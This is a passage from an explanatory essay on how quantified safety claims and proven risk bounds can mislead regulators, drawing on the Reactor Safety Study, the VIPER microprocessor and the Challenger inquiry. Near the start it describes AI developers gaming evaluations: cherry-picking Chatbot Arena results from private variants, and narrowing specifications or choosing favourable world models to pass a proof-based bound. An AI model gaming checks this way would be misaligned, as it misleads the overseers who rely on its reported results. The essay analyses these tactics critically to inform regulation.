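The grid company could likewise file the bound as "one in a million per grid per year" instead of the equivalent "one in 50 across a thousand grids over 20 years".

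### Adjusting what the proof takes for granted

If a computer checks the proof of a bound, the company can't lower the result by fudging a step, as the banks could. It still has an incentive to lower the result through its choice of assumptions.

If blackouts of more than 100,000 homes are too likely, the company could narrow the specification to count only those that last longer than six hours. It could also choose a more favorable world model. Suppose its engineers try five defensible storm models and get annual risks of 4, 9, 20, 50 and 80 in a million. Two of the five would meet a legal limit of ten in a million, and the company could file the lowest without mentioning the others.

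It could instead verify a smaller component. A proof about the program that sets generator output takes less work if it leaves out the code that reads measurements from substations, but Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in that kind of connecting code. The proof would still be valid in all of these cases.

So far this is an inference, because AI developers have filed hardly any proven bounds to study. There is better evidence that developers compete for favourable test scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

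Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if nothing has improved. If 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and a version that wins many votes may also be better. But Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was customised for conversation and differed from the model the public could download. An official who approved the public model on that score would have relied on a test of a different version.

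Evidence from test scores may not apply to proofs. A company that picks the best of 27 scores benefits partly from luck, whereas one that picks the best of five storm models benefits from favourable assumptions, which a meteorologist could read and challenge. No regulator enforced the rankings, so they show what companies do for publicity. If approval depended on the results, the incentive to pick favourable ones would probably be stronger, but so would the penalties for getting caught.

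A regulator could make such adjustments harder by fixing the period, the set of storms and the definition of a blackout before the company starts its calculations. It could also require the company to list every world model it tried. This would go further than the EU Code, which lets developers write their own tiers.

The German interest rates suggest also checking what the company does when its own money is at stake. Suppose it files an annual risk of one in a million but pays $50,000 a year for $100 million of insurance against a major blackout. At the filed risk, the expected payout is $100 a year. Some of the premium covers the insurer's costs and profit, but a gap that large would suggest that neither the company nor the insurer believes the filing.

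Behn and colleagues' doubts about official models would also apply to the fixed set of storms, since a company that knew the storms in advance could tune its controller to handle only those. The regulator could withhold some storms and simulate them only after the company had filed its proof.

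## Case histories: a reactor study, a verified microprocessor and the Space Shuttle

German supervisors could compare the banks' estimates with thousands of later defaults. No such record exists for rare disasters or for proofs about machines, so people who argue over numerical safety claims tend to cite individual cases. Three well-known cases are the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the British VIPER microprocessor and the Space Shuttle Challenger. None involved a quantified guarantee in the full sense. VIPER had a proof but no probability. The reactor study and NASA's managers gave probabilities without a proof, and the managers' figure did not match the record of past rockets.

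### One core melt in 20,000 years

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help it advise Congress on the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. A 1957 study had estimated only how much damage a large accident could do, because nobody then thought the probability could be estimated. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, believed he could now calculate it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

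The main danger was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and may release radioactive material. No commercial reactor had suffered one, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate its probability from the probabilities of smaller events. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that doesn't start, and works back to its possible causes. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling independently fails one time in 100, that sequence leads to a melt once in 100,000 years. The team added up the sequences it thought important and estimated about one melt per 20,000 years of operating a reactor. It put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, which gives a range from one melt per 4,000 years to one per 100,000.

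The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, published the study in October 1975 as WASH-1400. Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, quotes the press release as putting the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year, and as describing nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The study's Executive Summary made similar comparisons with car crashes, air travel and hurricanes. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) recounts that people, including Rasmussen himself, widely quoted the summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe.

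### What the Lewis group found

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, some of whom had criticised the study and others defended it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow and described them as, in general, "greatly understated".

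Their most striking example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail with a probability of (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affected all three rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team had no good way to choose between these models, so it multiplied the two results and took the square root:

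√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given a very different answer:

½ × (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The second figure is 500 times the first only because it uses a different type of average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The effect on the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system was probably much smaller. NRC staff later made their own estimate from 659 reactor-years of experience, which included one real case of a system that a test in Germany had found inoperable. Their figure was only four to five times the study's.

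Safety systems can also fail together for reasons that a calculation misses. In 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had broken rules that required the cables of redundant safety systems to run separately, so that one fire could not disable them all. But the operators improvised and saved the reactor, and the study mostly left that kind of skill out of its calculations. Lewis and colleagues found many errors that understated the risk and many that overstated it, and could not work out which were larger.

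Defenders of the study disputed how serious the problem was. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the firm Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a milder view from the Electric Power Research Institute, that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. The reviewers disagreed about whether the central figure was too high, but none of these reviews defended the factor of five as clearly wide enough.

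### Whether the numbers or the summary misled

The Executive Summary was misleading even where the calculations behind it were sound. Its comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The full study also estimated later cancers, genetic damage and contaminated land, which nobody had calculated systematically before. The team kept the label "fatalities" in the summary even though reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked for "early fatalities". Lewis and colleagues describe the summary as soothing in tone and by far the most widely read part of the study.

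A better summary would not have corrected the error bounds, though, because that mistake was in the calculations. Even an official who read the whole study, nearly a foot thick, would have come away too confident. She would also have had trouble checking it, since Lewis and colleagues complain that readers had to follow a single calculation from one appendix to another, often without reaching its end.

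Reviewers did use the study's numbers to catch at least one false reassurance given in words. The team wrote that if radioactive strontium leaked through groundwater into a fairly small river, its concentration would be "well below" the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues divided the study's figure for the leak by the river's flow and got a concentration ten times the limit.

The number of people the study misled is harder to determine. Lewis and colleagues report that some people had misused it to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, but nobody seems to have measured what readers believed before and after reading it. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when a television interviewer asked whether the findings might be right even if nobody could measure whether they were.

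### Keeping the method and dropping the total

In January 1979 Hendrie told Congress that the NRC was withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable. In the same statement, the NRC supported wider use of the method.

Lewis and colleagues had recommended this combination. They thought event trees and fault trees were sound, and most useful for identifying the most important accidents. An error that affects every route to an accident in the same way changes the total but not the ranking. The NRC's staff could now use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. They could distribute copies of the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached.

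An accident soon showed the value of the study's ranking of risks. The study had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. In March 1979, two months after the withdrawal, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a leak through a stuck valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

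The accident is weaker evidence about the total frequency of core melts. The US industry had accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years of operation by then. The chance of at least one melt in that time is about 2.5% at the study's central estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 12% at one per 4,000, the pessimistic end of its range. The central estimate was probably too low, but a single accident can't show by how much.

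One member of the Lewis group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and questioned whether anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the risk was far below the limit already shown by experience. The same doubt applies to the grid company, whose bound of one in a million is far below anything that operating records could confirm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to estimate such risks. In 1989 it published a draft successor to the study, covering five plants, and this time it asked for a peer review because the results would influence its policy on severe accidents.

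### How much of VIPER the proof covered

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft, reactor control, medical instruments and weapons. They wanted to prove the design correct because testing every possible combination of inputs and instructions on even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years.

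The engineers described the chip at several levels of detail, from a top level that specified what each instruction should do to a bottom level that specified the logic gates that would carry it out. Proving the design correct meant showing that each level did what the level above it required. An instruction to add two numbers, for example, might be correct at the top two levels and still give the wrong answer if the gates didn't match the description above them.

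Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* described a computer-generated proof that the top two levels were equivalent. Its subtitle, *The First Level*, made the scope clear, and a second report on the next level followed in 1988. American reviewers working for NASA examined the whole chain and found that proofs connected some of the levels but that the verification was incomplete. No proof therefore ruled out a fault in the chip, though this doesn't mean it had one.

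Promoters had nevertheless presented VIPER as a proven design. *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes the dispute that followed. Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the Ministry had misrepresented how much of the design had been proved. The Ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" meant.

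A court might have found that question difficult. Mathematicians routinely accept arguments that skip steps any expert could fill in, while a logician may require every step in machine-checkable form. By the looser standard, a mixture of proofs, simulations and careful inspection might count as a proof of the design. "Proven" can therefore be redefined as loosely as "very unlikely", and it confused VIPER's buyers even though the claim contained no number.

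The grid company could avoid such a dispute by listing every step between the legal limit and the software running on its machines, and stating whether it had proved, tested or merely inspected each one. An official who couldn't follow the proof could still see which steps it covered. Auditors of privacy software recently found a package whose proof no longer matched its code, so the need for such a list remains.

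### Four estimates for the same engines

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

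He also collected separate estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were much more optimistic than NASA's, so the estimates didn't split simply between engineers and managers. The people with more to gain from a reliable engine gave more optimistic estimates, but four estimates are too few to prove that this was the reason.

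Feynman made a rough calculation of his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. A reader who finds the guess too harsh can change it and redo the calculation.

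Managers had no comparable calculation for their figure. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought that very careful engineering might bring the failure rate for a solid-fuel booster below one in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of one in 100 would mean a booster failure on about one flight in 50. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were uncrewed, and that on a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

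The officials also wrote that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. The case is therefore a poor argument against quantifying risk, because NASA's managers, who had the most reassuring estimate, had rejected the usual methods for calculating one.

### Safety margins that disappeared

Feynman found the same problem in other reassuring figures. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber seals in a booster to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, which is a failure of the design even if the bridge stays up.

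NASA also had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". The model was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice what it predicted.

NASA had also loosened its rules for the engines' turbine blades. At first, it certified a part for only half the time that two samples had run without failing. After cracks appeared in some blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Officials then argued that a cracked blade didn't count as a failure unless it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. This looks much like a company narrowing its specification to get a better result. Feynman acknowledged that regular inspections might catch the cracks in time, and the engines worked perfectly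 on Challenger's last flight.

### Reassurance and disagreement from the same figures

In his conclusion, reproduced in Laboratorium (2003), Feynman considered that managers might have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean that they and their engineers were hardly communicating. He thought the most serious consequence was that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among the dead, but Feynman suspected that she understood the danger better than NASA's management implied, so her case doesn't clearly show that anyone was misled by the figure.

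Feynman did not show that NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure led to the Challenger launch. The arguments he describes for accepting the damaged seals relied mainly on the success of earlier flights with the same damage. Managers who reasoned that way might have launched without any estimate. Their estimate could have resulted from their confidence rather than caused it.

The numbers did make the disagreement obvious. If every group had called the risk "very low", the inquiry could have concluded that they agreed, just as "low" could have described all of the AI forecasters' conflicting estimates. But Feynman compared the figures only after the accident. A regulator could make the same comparison before approving the grid controller, by asking the company's managers, engineers and suppliers for separate estimates and requiring them to explain any large difference.

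The shuttle's later record also shows that a very low risk estimate can be easy to refute when it is badly wrong. Confirming the managers' figure of one in 100,000 per flight would have taken some 300,000 flights without a loss. The fleet flew only 135 times before it retired in 2011, but NASA lost two shuttles, which was enough to discredit the figure. If it had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At a risk of one in 100 per flight, the chance would have been about 39%.

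### Cases chosen because they went wrong

These histories show how assurances can go beyond the evidence. A summary can omit the uncertainties, promoters can describe a partial proof as a complete one, and managers can state a figure that their own engineers don't believe. Each has happened at least once, in organisations with capable technical staff, so a regulator should expect that they could happen with AI.

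We can't estimate from these three cases how often numerical safety claims are wrong because, as with the privacy audits, nobody chose them at random. We also can't tell whether the same organisations would have been more careful if they had described the risks in words, because nobody repeated the programmes without the numbers.

Successes are much less likely than failures to attract an inquiry. During the reactor study, Rasmussen's team discovered that a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. The problem had been fixed in the affected reactors by the time Lewis and colleagues reported. If the repair prevented an accident, nobody will write a case history about it. To find out how often numerical claims mislead, researchers would have to sample claims when they are filed, before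 anyone knows which will fail, and count repairs like this one as well as disasters.
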